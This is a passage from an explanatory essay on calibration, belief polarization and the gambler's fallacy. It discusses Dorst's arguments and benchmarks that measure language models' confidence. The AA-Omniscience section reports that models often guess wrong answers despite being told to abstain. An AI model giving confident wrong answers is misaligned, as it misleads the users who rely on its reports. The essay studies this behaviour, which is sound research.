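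*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a pattern that is harder to defend. Models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answers were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. The fact that someone chose an answer can be some evidence for it, if they chose it for good reasons. But these models' confidence hardly distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, so their choice of an answer was little reason to believe it.

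*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave one person and a range of models the same test. The person got 70.5% of the questions right, with a Brier score of 0.105, which would have placed them among the top three models. The best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% right but did not have the best Brier score. One person's results are weak evidence about people in general, but the comparison shows that some models were no worse calibrated than a careful person, and that a more accurate model can be less well calibrated than a less accurate one.

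### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions and tells the model that it is better to abstain than to give a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A second measure, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

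wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

and is roughly how often a model guesses when it does not know. In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and a model that refused every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but guessed on 81% of the questions it failed.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67, with 79% of all questions answered correctly. The highest net score a year earlier was 4.8. Guess rates still vary widely. The same page gives Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, a guess rate of about 57%. The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. On the older version of the test, Artificial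 Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly.

A well-calibrated model can have a high guess rate. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answers to 80 questions and 10% sure of its answers to another 20, and both percentages are accurate. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer the 80 and skip the 20. It will get 64 right and 16 wrong. Of the 36 questions it didn't get right, it answered 16, so its guess rate is 44%, even though it is perfectly calibrated and followed the best policy. A model that skipped every question would have a guess rate of 0%. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

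The rate can rise when a model knows more. A model with results like Claude Fable 5.2's, with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 skipped, would have a guess rate of 12/21, or 57%. If it had known the answer to one of the nine questions it skipped, the rate would have been 12/20, or 60%. The rate now affects the firm's overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test has a weight of 10% and the avoidance of guessing has a separate weight of 5%. With those weights, the model in the example would lose a small fraction of a point by getting one more question right.

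A measured hallucination rate can depend more on the questions and scoring than on the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% after what it described as fixes to its figures. Artificial Analysis had measured a rate of 51% for the same model using its own questions.

### Questions that models have already failed

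Test makers want questions that the best models can't all answer, so they often try out questions on models and keep the hard ones. Jackson and colleagues did this with models from many companies. The current version of their test also leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models had not changed.

This kind of selection can make a calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a new model is 80% confident in each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The test maker keeps only the questions that an older model failed. The two models learned from similar text and tend to make the same mistakes, so the older model failed 80 of the 800 questions that the new one got right and 120 of the 200 that it got wrong. On the resulting 200-question test, the new model is still 80% confident in each answer, but only 80 answers,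 or 40%, are right.

The model's confidence is reasonable here. The test maker knows that another model failed every question on the test, but this model doesn't. Dorst's condition of Deference therefore fails, so the gap is poor evidence of irrationality. If the instructions explained how the test maker had chosen the questions, the model should lower its confidence from 80%.

The guess rate is less sensitive to this problem because it counts only the questions that a model failed. Removing questions that the model got right changes its accuracy, net score and calibration error, but not its guess rate.

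### Why the excuse does not carry over to developers

Calvin, Dorst's imaginary test-taker, can be blameless for his poor calibration because he has never seen which of his answers were right. A developer, however, can check a model's answers against the correct ones and change the model's confidence. Suppose the training text justified the model's 80% confidence in a certain kind of answer. Once the developer learns that such answers are right 60% of the time, 60% is the better figure for the next question of that kind, and leaving the model at 80% would mean ignoring evidence.

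The model usually can't make this correction on its own, because it normally receives no feedback after a conversation ends on whether its answer was right. Training is the main source of that feedback, so calibration training serves the same purpose for a model as a record of past results would for Calvin.

The defence does give developers a reason to choose training questions carefully. In the example above, training on the 200 selected questions would teach the model to say 40% about answers that are right 80% of the time on the full set. This would make a calibrated model underconfident, and its users would doubt answers they should rely on. To avoid this, the developer needs training questions that resemble the ones people will ask, including the easy ones.

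Training with a Brier penalty corrects both overconfidence and underconfidence. But a reward for hedging, or for a low guess rate alone, would keep pushing a model towards caution even after its confidence was accurate.

### When calibration fails to transfer or to inform

Even with well-chosen questions, calibration learned on one subject may not carry over to another. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question used in training and 0.21 on the other question sets. The second figure is still about half the model's error before this training, so some of the calibration did transfer, but a user who expected an error of 0.03 on other kinds of question would be misled. With training on mathematics instead, the new reward reduced the error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that first showed the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about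 uncertainty had even better calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects fell sharply.

A model's confidence can also be calibrated but almost uninformative. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. One gives 60% confidence every time. The other gives 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, with zero calibration error, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this difference, at 0.24 for the first model and 0.15 for the second.

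*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models, Qwen and Jais, on medical exam questions. Qwen gave more than 99% confidence to its answers on 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number and leaves its answers unchanged, removed most of the calibration error. Qwen's confidence then ranged from 27% to 83%, which still gave users some guidance. But Jais's confidence on 98% of the Arabic questions ended up at around 27% to 35%, close to the accuracy of random guessing. Its calibration error was low mostly because its low confidence matched its low accuracy.

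## Belief polarization: an experiment with word puzzles

Belief polarization, unlike calibration, concerns how confidence changes. People who disagree often move further apart after seeing the same evidence. In a typical experiment, psychologists recruit people with opposite views on a question such as whether guns increase safety, and show everyone the same two studies, one supporting each side. People tend to find the study that supports their view more convincing, and on average each side becomes more confident in its original view. Lord, Ross and Lepper published the classic experiment of this kind in 1979.

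The usual explanation of belief polarization is that people adopt the beliefs of those around them, look for confirmation and become overconfident. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts most of this psychology but denies that it shows irrationality. He argues that people can polarize by responding rationally to ambiguous evidence.

### Why different background beliefs are not enough

Bayes' rule allows two people to draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence if their background beliefs differ, and Jern, Chang and Kemp worked out such cases in 2014. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann is 60% confident that a drug works and Bob is 40% confident. The manufacturer then publishes a favourable report. Ann trusts the company, and thought it had a 60% chance of publishing such a report if the drug works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Bob thinks the company publishes favourable reports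 mainly to cover up failures, so he put the chances at 30% if the drug works and 60% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the report should raise Ann's confidence to 75% and lower Bob's to 25%.

Neither of them could have predicted this, though. Ann gave the report a 48% chance of appearing, and without it her confidence would have fallen to 46%. The average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thought each one, was

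0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.46 = 0.60

which is where she started. The same holds in every standard Bayesian model. Philosophers call the rule Reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property:

present credence = expected value of future rational credence

The rule is intuitive. If you expect a rational, better-informed version of yourself to be more confident of something, you seem to have a reason to be more confident of it now.

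But people can often predict which way their own opinions will move. Dorst gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Cohen had no opinion on whether there is a real distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so he could predict his future opinion from his choice of university, even though that choice was no evidence about the question. Most of us also expect to be more worried after an hour of looking up a strange symptom online. If these changes are rational, then rationality can't require Reflection.

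### The value of evidence

Dorst needs another test of whether a change of mind is rational, because without one he could call any change rational. He uses the value of evidence, by which an update is rational if, beforehand, you would rather let your future self make your decisions than make them now. This is equivalent to expecting your new credences to be at least as accurate as your present ones on every reasonable measure. It also protects you from a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

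Philosophers have commonly thought that this test implies Reflection. Dorst proves that it does so only if rational people are always certain what the rational credence is, in which case the two requirements are equivalent. Without that certainty, evidence can be ambiguous. He proves that whenever someone could value a piece of ambiguous evidence, there are infinitely many priors from which the update is valuable but violates Reflection.

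He also points out that people polarize most when evidence is mixed, complex or hard to interpret, and that the effect often disappears when researchers make the evidence clearer. When evidence is this difficult, it also seems reasonable to doubt your own judgment.

### A search for a missing word

To show how this could happen, Dorst describes a woman called Haley, who sees a string of letters with gaps and has seven seconds to decide whether any English word fits. For example, "planet" fits P?A?ET. Haley knows that a fair coin determined which string she sees, and that a word fits if it landed heads and none does if it landed tails. Her credence in heads is therefore the same as her credence that a word fits, and it starts at 1/2.

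Suppose that Haley finds half of the words that exist. On the standard Bayesian account, she learns only whether she found one. If she did, her credence that there is a word rises to 1. If she didn't, two possibilities remain, a missed word (prior 1/4) and no word (prior 1/2), so her credence falls to 1/3.

Dorst thinks this overlooks the vague sense someone may have that the letters look like part of a word, even when they haven't found one. In his model, this sense makes it rational for Haley to be 2/3 confident that there is a word when she has missed one, and 1/3 confident when there is none. But she can't be sure whether she is picking up a real hint, so she can't be sure which level of confidence is rational.

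| What happens | Prior probability | Standard posterior | Dorst's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected value | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

The last figure in the table is

1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 7/12

or about 0.58, so Haley can expect her rational credence in heads to rise. Yet in each of the three cases, the credence in Dorst's model is closer to the truth than the 1/2 she began with. On the standard account, she becomes less accurate whenever she misses a word. The expected Brier penalty is 0.25 if she doesn't look at the puzzle, 0.17 on the standard account and 0.08 in Dorst's model.

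Her credence drifts upwards because it is easier to recognise that there is a word than that there isn't. If there is one, her credence rises by 0.33 on average, and if there is none, it falls by only 0.17. A second person, Thomas, gets a string with a word if the same coin landed tails. By the same reasoning, his credence in heads should drift downwards, so the two can expect their credences to diverge.

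### The experiment

Dorst tested this on 250 English speakers recruited online, and registered his main predictions in advance. Half were in Haley's position, with clearer evidence when a coin landed heads, and half were in Thomas's. He also varied the kind of evidence, showing some people word puzzles and others a marble drawn from an urn. For the heads group, the urn held one black and one coloured marble if the coin landed heads, and two coloured marbles if it landed tails.

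The urns help test a rival explanation, that people might drift because they don't react enough to weak evidence. In the word puzzles, people can get strong evidence that there is a word but only weak evidence that there isn't. The urns have the same imbalance, because a black marble proves that the coin landed heads, while a coloured one is weak evidence of tails. But the urns involve little ambiguity, since the correct credence in heads after a coloured marble is exactly 1/3.

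Each person saw evidence about four coin tosses. Dorst left out 25 people who failed attention checks. The others ended with these average credences that the coins had landed heads:

| Evidence | Heads group | Tails group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Marbles from urns | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The two groups moved apart in both conditions, but much more with the word puzzles. The interaction between group and type of evidence, which measures whether ambiguity widened the gap, was statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps ran from 7 to 23 points. Dorst had not planned these two analyses. He had planned only to compare the confidence intervals for the two gaps, which also favoured his prediction. One of his six main predictions failed, because the heads group was not significantly more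 confident with word puzzles than with urns.

A further test bears more directly on the model. If people pick up hints that a word exists, those who miss a word should be more confident that there is one than those who had no word to find. Among people who said they hadn't found one, average confidence was 42% when there was a word and 39% when there wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Dorst then noticed that many people who said they had found a word were not very confident of it, so he counted only those who reported 100% confidence as having found one. The averages became 52% and 45%, a significant difference. He had not registered this second analysis, and it counts someone who found a word but was only 95% sure of it as having missed it, which would raise the average for puzzles with a word even if nobody picked up hints.

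The experiment therefore supports the claim that searches of this kind push people apart, but gives much weaker support to the claim that this polarization is rational. People may simply fail to lower their confidence enough when they don't find a word. The urn results show that a general tendency to adjust too little is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but people could discount their own failed searches in particular. Dorst also notes that, although he could predict which way participants would move, the experiment doesn't show that they could have predicted it themselves.

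### From a small drift to a confident disagreement

A rise from 50% to 58% is far from the confident disagreements found in politics. Dorst produces confident disagreement by repeating the puzzle with many independent coins. Haley becomes certain that some coins landed heads, because she found the words, and stays unsure about the rest. In a typical run of 100 puzzles, her average credence in heads would be about 58%. If she treats the coins as independent, she should then be about 97% confident that more than half of them landed heads, up from a little under 50% at the start. Thomas would become equally confident that most landed tails. Learning each other's opinions would change little, because both expected this disagreement from the start.

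This requires Dorst to weaken his own test of rationality. That test, the full value of evidence, allows a small expected drift but not a large, confident one. If Haley were 90% sure that she would become 90% confident that most coins landed heads, the test would require her to be at least 81% confident already. The test also carries over from one step to the next, so a series of steps that each pass it can't lead Haley to opinions she would now reject. If she now trusts the opinions she will have after the first puzzle, and at that point she would trust the opinions she will have after the second, then she must trust the second set now.

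In Dorst's solution, Haley forgets the letters after each puzzle but remembers her credence. Since she can no longer check whether the string looked like a word, it is rational for her to keep that credence, and this removes the ambiguity before the next puzzle. Forgetting fails the full test, because nobody who might lose information prefers their future opinions on every subject. But Dorst argues that an update is rational if it is valuable with respect to the questions you should care about. Haley cares about the coins, not the letters, and no step is expected to make her less accurate about the coins. The whole series still leads her to a conclusion she would have rejected at the start.

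Dorst calls this construction "rather baroque" and suspects that a slightly stricter test would rule it out. That test would require each step to be valuable also for the question of which opinions about the coins are rational. Readers who insist on the full test can accept his argument about small drifts and still regard predictable, confident polarization as irrational.

### Confirmation bias as a search for flaws

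Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. In the experiments with mixed evidence, people usually spend more time on the study they disagree with, looking for flaws, and often find real ones. Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that this can be reasonable, since a surprising result deserves more scrutiny. But he thought it could justify polarization only in people who don't realise they are being selective. Someone who knows they examined only one study closely should not be surprised to have found flaws only in that one.

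Dorst thinks even people who know they are being selective can polarize rationally, because a search for a flaw resembles a search for a word. If you find a flaw, you know how to respond, but if you don't, the study may be sound or you may have missed something. Searching for flaws in studies that oppose your view will therefore tend to strengthen your view. In one of his examples, someone who is 25% confident that guns increase safety examines a study that supports the claim. Their expected confidence afterwards is 24.2%, because finding a flaw would lower it by more than a failed search should raise it.

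Dorst argues that people who care about the truth can have reason to examine opposing studies more closely, because doing so is more likely to give a clear result. In his view, people are better at finding flaws in arguments they disagree with, partly because becoming convinced of something involves learning how to answer objections to it. He simulated two groups that began with 50% credence and always examined whichever of two studies they expected to teach them more. Each group was better at finding flaws on a different side. Their average credences ended at about 60% and 39%.

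Dorst cites several findings that fit this account. Telling people to be unbiased or accurate does not prevent the effect, but getting them to examine both sides equally does. People who think harder about the evidence often polarize more. We would also expect much of this if people looked for flaws in order to protect their opinions, so the findings don't settle whether the process is rational. Examining both sides with equal care seems to be a remedy on either account.

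### Is failing to find a word evidence?

The most serious objection is that Haley's evidence isn't ambiguous. Before she sees the puzzle, she can say how likely she is to find a word, to miss one, or to get a puzzle without one. When the time is up, she knows whether she has found one. If she hasn't, that failure is evidence, and by Bayes' rule her probability that there is a word should be 1/3. If she also feels that the letters look like a word, that feeling is further evidence, and she should have a view about how often it occurs.

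Suppose, for example, that she gets this feeling with two thirds of the words she misses and with one third of the strings that have no word. After a failed search, her credence should be 1/2 if she has the feeling and 1/5 if she doesn't. She has a 1/4 chance of finding a word, a 1/3 chance of failing with the feeling and a 5/12 chance of failing without it, so the expected value of her credence is

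1/4 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 5/12 × 1/5 = 1/2

and Reflection holds again. On this view, a predictable drift shows that Haley hadn't worked out her prior beliefs fully or made a mistake in applying them. Such mistakes are understandable, since nobody can keep track of every possible piece of evidence, but they are still mistakes.

Dorst replies that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, namely that people who can respond to a difference between two situations can also tell with certainty which one they are in. He thinks this is often false. A person can be humble without knowing it, and can understand an argument without being sure they have. In the same way, Haley's credence can respond to a hint in the letters even though she isn't sure there was one.

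This reply limits Dorst's defence to people who have good reason to doubt their own reasoning. In his model, a credence of 2/3 is rational only when there is a word. If Haley knew that her credence was 2/3 and that she was rational, she could conclude with certainty that there is a word. To prevent this, Dorst says that she can know what her credence is but must doubt whether it is the rational one. Probably everyone has good reason for such doubt, but it means that Haley can't tell whether her credence is rational.

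The protection against losing bets is also limited to bets with terms fixed in advance. Suppose Haley agrees to sell a bet that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, at whatever price matches her credence after the puzzle. If there is no word, she sells it for 67 cents and has to pay out a dollar. If she has missed a word, she sells it for 33 cents and pays nothing, and if she has found one, the price is zero. On average she loses 1/12 of a dollar, or about 8 cents, which equals the drift from 1/2 to 7/12. The loss isn't guaranteed, so this isn't a Dutch book, but Haley could foresee it, and to avoid it she would have to refuse to trade at prices that she will later consider fair.

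### Testing models for predictable beliefs

Researchers have begun to use Reflection as a test for language models. It has the attraction that nobody needs to know the right answers, because the test only compares a model's earlier and later confidence. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, asked whether a model's starting belief predicts how its belief will change as it reasons. They fitted this line to many questions:

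change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, and under Reflection it should be zero. A positive score means that the model tends to move further in the direction it already favoured, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, for example, a belief that starts at 80% rises on average by 6 points more than one that starts at 20%.

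They tested six models of the time, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step. Its estimates correlated well with those of two human readers, at 0.88 and 0.72, though on only about 20 problems each.

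When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The average score per step was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for contested opinions. Telling the models to be critical of their own views made almost no difference to the overall average (0.072 with the instruction, 0.075 without it). When two copies of a model debated each other instead, none of the scores for forecasts differed significantly from zero.

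In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. They gave five newer models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a series of simulated laboratory problems, such as choosing ingredients for a chemical reaction. The models proposed experiments in batches and saw the results of each batch before planning the next. All five over-reacted to the new results, so that high beliefs tended to fall and low ones to rise. The first batch of data moved their beliefs about three times as far as later batches did.

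Models in the first study had a fixed question and only their own reasoning to add, while those in the second kept receiving data. The same model could tend to stick to its opinion when reasoning alone and change it too much in response to new results. Training a model to give less weight to its initial opinion might reduce the first problem but make the second worse.

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the test. Researchers can only estimate a model's beliefs, and the estimates contain random errors. If one estimate happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower, which looks like over-reaction. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent, the uncorrected score was −0.035, and the corrected score was indistinguishable from zero. The models still over-reacted after the correction. These random errors lower the score, so they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues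 found.

### What a failed test shows

If Dorst is right, a model can fail this test without being irrational. A model that reasons about a forecast is searching for considerations, much as Haley searches for words, and it may be better at finding some kinds than others. But his theorem covers only drift that comes from steps that can be expected to improve accuracy. Researchers can check whether the steps do so on questions with known answers.

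He and colleagues found that set-ups with scores further from zero tended to produce less accurate forecasts, which suggests that the entrenchment was harmful. But they also report that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. Both findings can be true if reasoning helps least where the model is most entrenched.

A positive Martingale Score can also come from a first answer that was too cautious. Suppose a model starts at 60% on claims that are true 80% of the time and at 40% on claims that are true 20% of the time, and that it moves to 80% and 20% after reasoning. Its changes are perfectly predictable from its first answers, so its Martingale Score is very high. But its average Brier penalty has fallen from 0.20 to 0.16, and its final answers are perfectly calibrated. Training the model to stop revising its answers would leave it with the overly cautious first ones.

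A model can also easily pass the test without reasoning well. For example, a model that gives every claim a 50% probability and never changes that estimate satisfies Reflection perfectly. Akke and colleagues similarly say of their own results that an agent can satisfy the rule and still choose poor experiments, or violate it and do the task well.

These examples matter because researchers have already started to train models for this kind of consistency. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They fine-tuned the model with a penalty for drift, which reduced the drift without lowering accuracy. The case for removing drift is stronger here than in Haley's situation,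 because the model's earlier answers add no new information about the question.

When reasoning turns up new considerations, penalizing predictable changes is a poor way to debias a model unless the developer also rewards accuracy. He and colleagues suggest training on their score and then checking whether the Brier score improves as well. If predictability fell but accuracy didn't improve, the training would have made the model look more rational without making it more reliable.

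### Reasoners that can keep their evidence

Much of Dorst's defence depends on human limits. Haley has seven seconds, can't be sure she has considered every word, and forgets the letters afterwards. A computer program with a word list could try all 676 ways of filling the two gaps in P?A?ET almost instantly and determine whether any word fits, which would remove the ambiguity. Drifting on this task would therefore be unjustified for a model with access to such a program.

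Most searches have no complete list of possibilities to check. Nobody can list every possible flaw in a study of gun laws, for example, so a model that has looked for flaws and found none may reasonably be unsure what to conclude. The excuse for small, expected drifts can therefore apply to models as well as to people. The excuse for confident polarization is weaker for models, because it relies on forgetting, and a model can often keep a record of what it examined and go back to the cases where its search failed.

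The record has to contain more than the model's current credence. *Same Answer, Different Future*, a 2026 paper on stored evidence, uses the example of a coin with an unknown bias.

 

An observer who begins with every possible bias equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should expect heads on the next toss with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that the two counts are as good as a full record of the tosses, but the probability alone is not. Someone who has seen 4 heads in 8 tosses and someone who has seen 32 in 64 should both say 50%. After three more heads, the first should go to 62% and the second only to 52%. A model that saved only "50%" could not work out how far to move. Haley has a similar problem, since she keeps her credence in each coin but loses what she would need to reconsider it.

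A model can have the evidence available and still use it poorly. In experiments by Akke and colleagues, models with all the earlier results in their prompts kept proposing candidates close to those they had already tried, even when they wrote that they intended to explore. When the researchers removed the list of results and let two of the models learn from the data only through a statistical tool, those models explored more, but the effect on overall performance was mixed.

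Stored evidence can also help settle disagreements. Dorst observes that Haley and Thomas could disagree less if they told each other which words they had found, but that people rarely have the time or memory to go through all their reasons. If each of them finds half of the words that exist, together they would know for certain the results of about half of the coin tosses. Two models that had searched opposite sides of a question could exchange complete lists of the flaws they had found, which would be more informative than averaging their final credences.

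## The gambler's fallacy: learning from short random sequences

The gambler's fallacy is the tendency to expect a random process to switch more often than it does, such as thinking that tails is "due" after a fair coin has landed heads several times. Tversky and Kahneman explained it as a belief in the "law of small numbers". People wrongly expect heads and tails to balance out in a short sequence of flips as they do in a long one.

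Dorst (2024) argues in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* that people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly would often show the same tendency. Unlike his defence of polarization, this argument doesn't depend on ambiguous evidence. These Bayesians always know what their evidence supports, but they have too little of it to be sure what kind of process they are watching.

### Three hypotheses about a parking space

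Dorst's example is an office worker called Baylee, who notices each day whether a Prius or a Jeep has taken the front parking space. She knows that each car gets it half the time in the long run. In fact the days are independent, but she doesn't know that, and considers three hypotheses:

- *Switchy*: after a streak, a switch is more likely than not. This would be true if the driver who lost left home earlier the next day. Drawing cards without replacement works this way, because each red card makes a black one more likely.
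- *Steady*: the chance is always 50%, as with a fair coin.
- *Sticky*: after a streak, a continuation is more likely than not. This would be true if the losing driver got discouraged and stopped trying.

Suppose that, after the current streak, the chance of a switch is 0.5 + c under Switchy and 0.5 − c under Sticky. Baylee's credence in a switch should be the average over the three hypotheses, weighted by her credence in each, which simplifies to

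0.5 + c × (credence in Switchy − credence in Sticky)

She should therefore expect a switch whenever she thinks Switchy is more likely than Sticky, even if she thinks Steady is the most likely of the three.

In Dorst's post *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, a short version of the paper, Baylee starts with credences of 25% in Switchy, 50% in Steady and 25% in Sticky. She then sees a sequence such as PPPPJPJPJJ, with five switches and four continuations. The post gives her average posteriors as 20.2%, 70.4% and 9.3%. If the three hypotheses put the chance of a switch at 70%, 50% and 30%, her credence in a switch is

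0.202 × 0.7 + 0.704 × 0.5 + 0.093 × 0.3 = 0.52

The posteriors are averages from simulations, not results for this one sequence. With the hypotheses from the paper's main simulations, Bayes' rule gives posteriors of about 23%, 62% and 15% for these ten outcomes, and a 51% credence in a switch.

### Why a fair process counts against streaks

In those simulations, the chance of a switch under Switchy is 58% after a single outcome, 66% after two in a row, 74% after three, and so on up to 90% after five. Under Sticky, those are the chances that the streak continues, so the chance of a switch is 42%, 34%, 26% and so on. Switchy tends to end a streak early, which brings the chance of a switch back close to 50%, while Sticky tends to prolong it, which moves the chance further from 50%. Switchy's sequences therefore look more like those of a fair coin.

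The table illustrates the effect by applying Bayes' rule to every possible pattern of four outcomes, starting from the 25/50/25 priors. Each pattern also stands for its opposite (HHHH includes TTTT), which leaves eight patterns, all equally likely with a fair coin.

| Outcomes | Posterior for Switchy | Posterior for Sticky |
|---|---|---|
| HHHH | 7% | 50% |
| HTTT | 17% | 33% |
| HHTT | 24.2% | 23.8% |
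| HHHT | 23% | 22% |
| HTHH | 29% | 21% |
| HHTH | 33% | 17% |
| HTTH | 33% | 17% |
| HTHT | 38% | 14% |
| Average | 25.3% | 24.6% |

Six of the eight patterns leave Switchy ahead, though two only barely. A fair coin usually provides weak evidence for Switchy and occasionally strong evidence for Sticky. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the two balance exactly. The average posteriors still differ because a posterior can't exceed 100%, which limits the effect of very strong evidence. HHHH is 7.6 times as likely under Sticky as under Switchy, but it raises the credence in Sticky only from 25% to 50%.

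After four outcomes, most Bayesians would expect a switch, but the few who saw long streaks expect a continuation so strongly that the average credence in a switch is 48.5%. With longer sequences, this average rises above 50%. Dorst reports that after 50 outcomes it is 51.4%, and the average posteriors are 83% for Steady, 14% for Switchy and 3% for Sticky. These figures are also averages over many simulated sequences, so some individuals would expect a continuation.

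### Limited memory

An effect of 1.4 percentage points is small, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. The simulated people in the paper start with equal credence in the three hypotheses. After 150 outcomes they are on average about 95% confident of Steady, and most adults have seen more coin tosses than that.

Dorst replies that nobody remembers every toss they have seen. He simulated people who see 1,000 tosses but remember only how many heads there were in each block of 50. They can't count switches, but they still get some evidence about streaks, because long streaks would produce lopsided blocks. They rule out Sticky much faster than Switchy, and on average they estimate a 45.8% chance that a streak of three will continue. Seeing more tosses doesn't correct this if they still remember only the number of heads in each block.

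As a streak grows, people first become more inclined to expect a switch, and then start to expect a continuation. This pattern is hard to explain as a simple belief that outcomes balance out, but Dorst's model also reproduces it. In one of his simulations with limited memory, the average credence in a continuation was 47.5% after one outcome, 44.5% after a streak of three and 57.1% after a streak of eight. It rises after a long streak because a long streak is evidence for Sticky. Dorst did not fit the model to the data, and he used different amounts of memory for different comparisons, so the match in the overall pattern is better evidence than the match in particular numbers.

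### How much depends on the choice of hypotheses

At least one reader tried to reproduce the result and found no effect. Dorst replied that the effect appears only if the tendency to switch or continue builds up over at least two steps. If Switchy always gave a switch a 60% chance and Sticky always 40%, only the numbers of switches and continuations would matter. A fair coin produces equally many of each on average, so neither hypothesis would have an advantage. If the tendency built up over a run of alternations instead of a streak, the effect would reverse, and Bayesians would tend to expect repeats.

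Even small changes to the hypotheses can matter for a particular sequence. The paper also describes a two-step version, in which Switchy gives a switch a 60% chance after one outcome and 70% after two or more. In that version, the sequence PPPPJPJPJJ slightly favours Sticky, and Baylee's credence in a switch falls just below 50%.

Dorst tested many variations. The effect persisted when his simulated people were unsure of the long-run rate, of how strong the tendency was, or of how many steps it took to build up, and when the chances depended on a count of recent outcomes instead of the current streak. These are plausible models of tiredness, momentum and running out of cards. But the argument shows that one natural family of hypotheses leads to the gambler's fallacy, not that every Bayesian will commit it.

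### Is it still a fallacy?

Suppose that a quarter of the processes Baylee meets are switchy, half are steady and a quarter are sticky. Her predictions would then be perfectly calibrated over all the processes. She seems to make an error only because Dorst looks at the steady ones alone, just as the perfectly calibrated Bianca looked overconfident when researchers selected the tests on which she was unlucky. Baylee also could not predict from her own point of view that Sticky would lose more support than Switchy, so she satisfies Reflection.

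The defence therefore depends on whether her priors are reasonable. They seem reasonable for a parking space, but much less so for a coin. Someone with a 1% credence that a coin is switchy, and none that it is sticky, should put the chance of tails after three heads at 50.24%, which is too close to 50% for anyone to notice the difference.

Dorst points out that few people can be certain that coin tosses are independent. A coin caught in the hand lands with the same side up as it started about 51% of the time, so the last result can affect the next one if people toss the coin again from the way it landed. But this makes a repeat more likely, so it doesn't justify expecting tails after a run of heads.

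Dorst also argues that anyone who expects a switch either doesn't know that the tosses are independent or isn't using that knowledge. This may be true, but it doesn't excuse someone who has just read that the coin is fair and each toss independent, because that person has the relevant information and fails to use it. Dorst's model covers people who have to learn from experience how a process behaves.

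### Predictions and credences

Dorst's explanation requires people's credences, not just their guesses, to favour a switch. Guesses can exaggerate a small difference in credence. If everyone thought a continuation was 48% likely and guessed the more likely outcome, they would all predict a switch. In one of Dorst's simulations, the average credence in a continuation after a streak of two was 45.1%, but only 25.1% of people would have predicted one.

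Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, tested this by showing independent random sequences of coloured balls to 750 American adults recruited online. People showed a significant gambler's fallacy when they had to predict the next colour, but the researchers did not find one when people gave probabilities. They also could not reproduce the predictions by assuming that people drew samples from their stated probabilities, which is how Dorst's model produces predictions.

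If this result holds, it counts against Dorst's explanation, because the fallacy would come from how people choose an answer rather than from what they believe. It would also make the fallacy less serious. Someone who thinks heads and tails are equally likely but has to guess one loses no expected accuracy by always guessing the opposite of the last flip, unless an opponent can exploit the habit.

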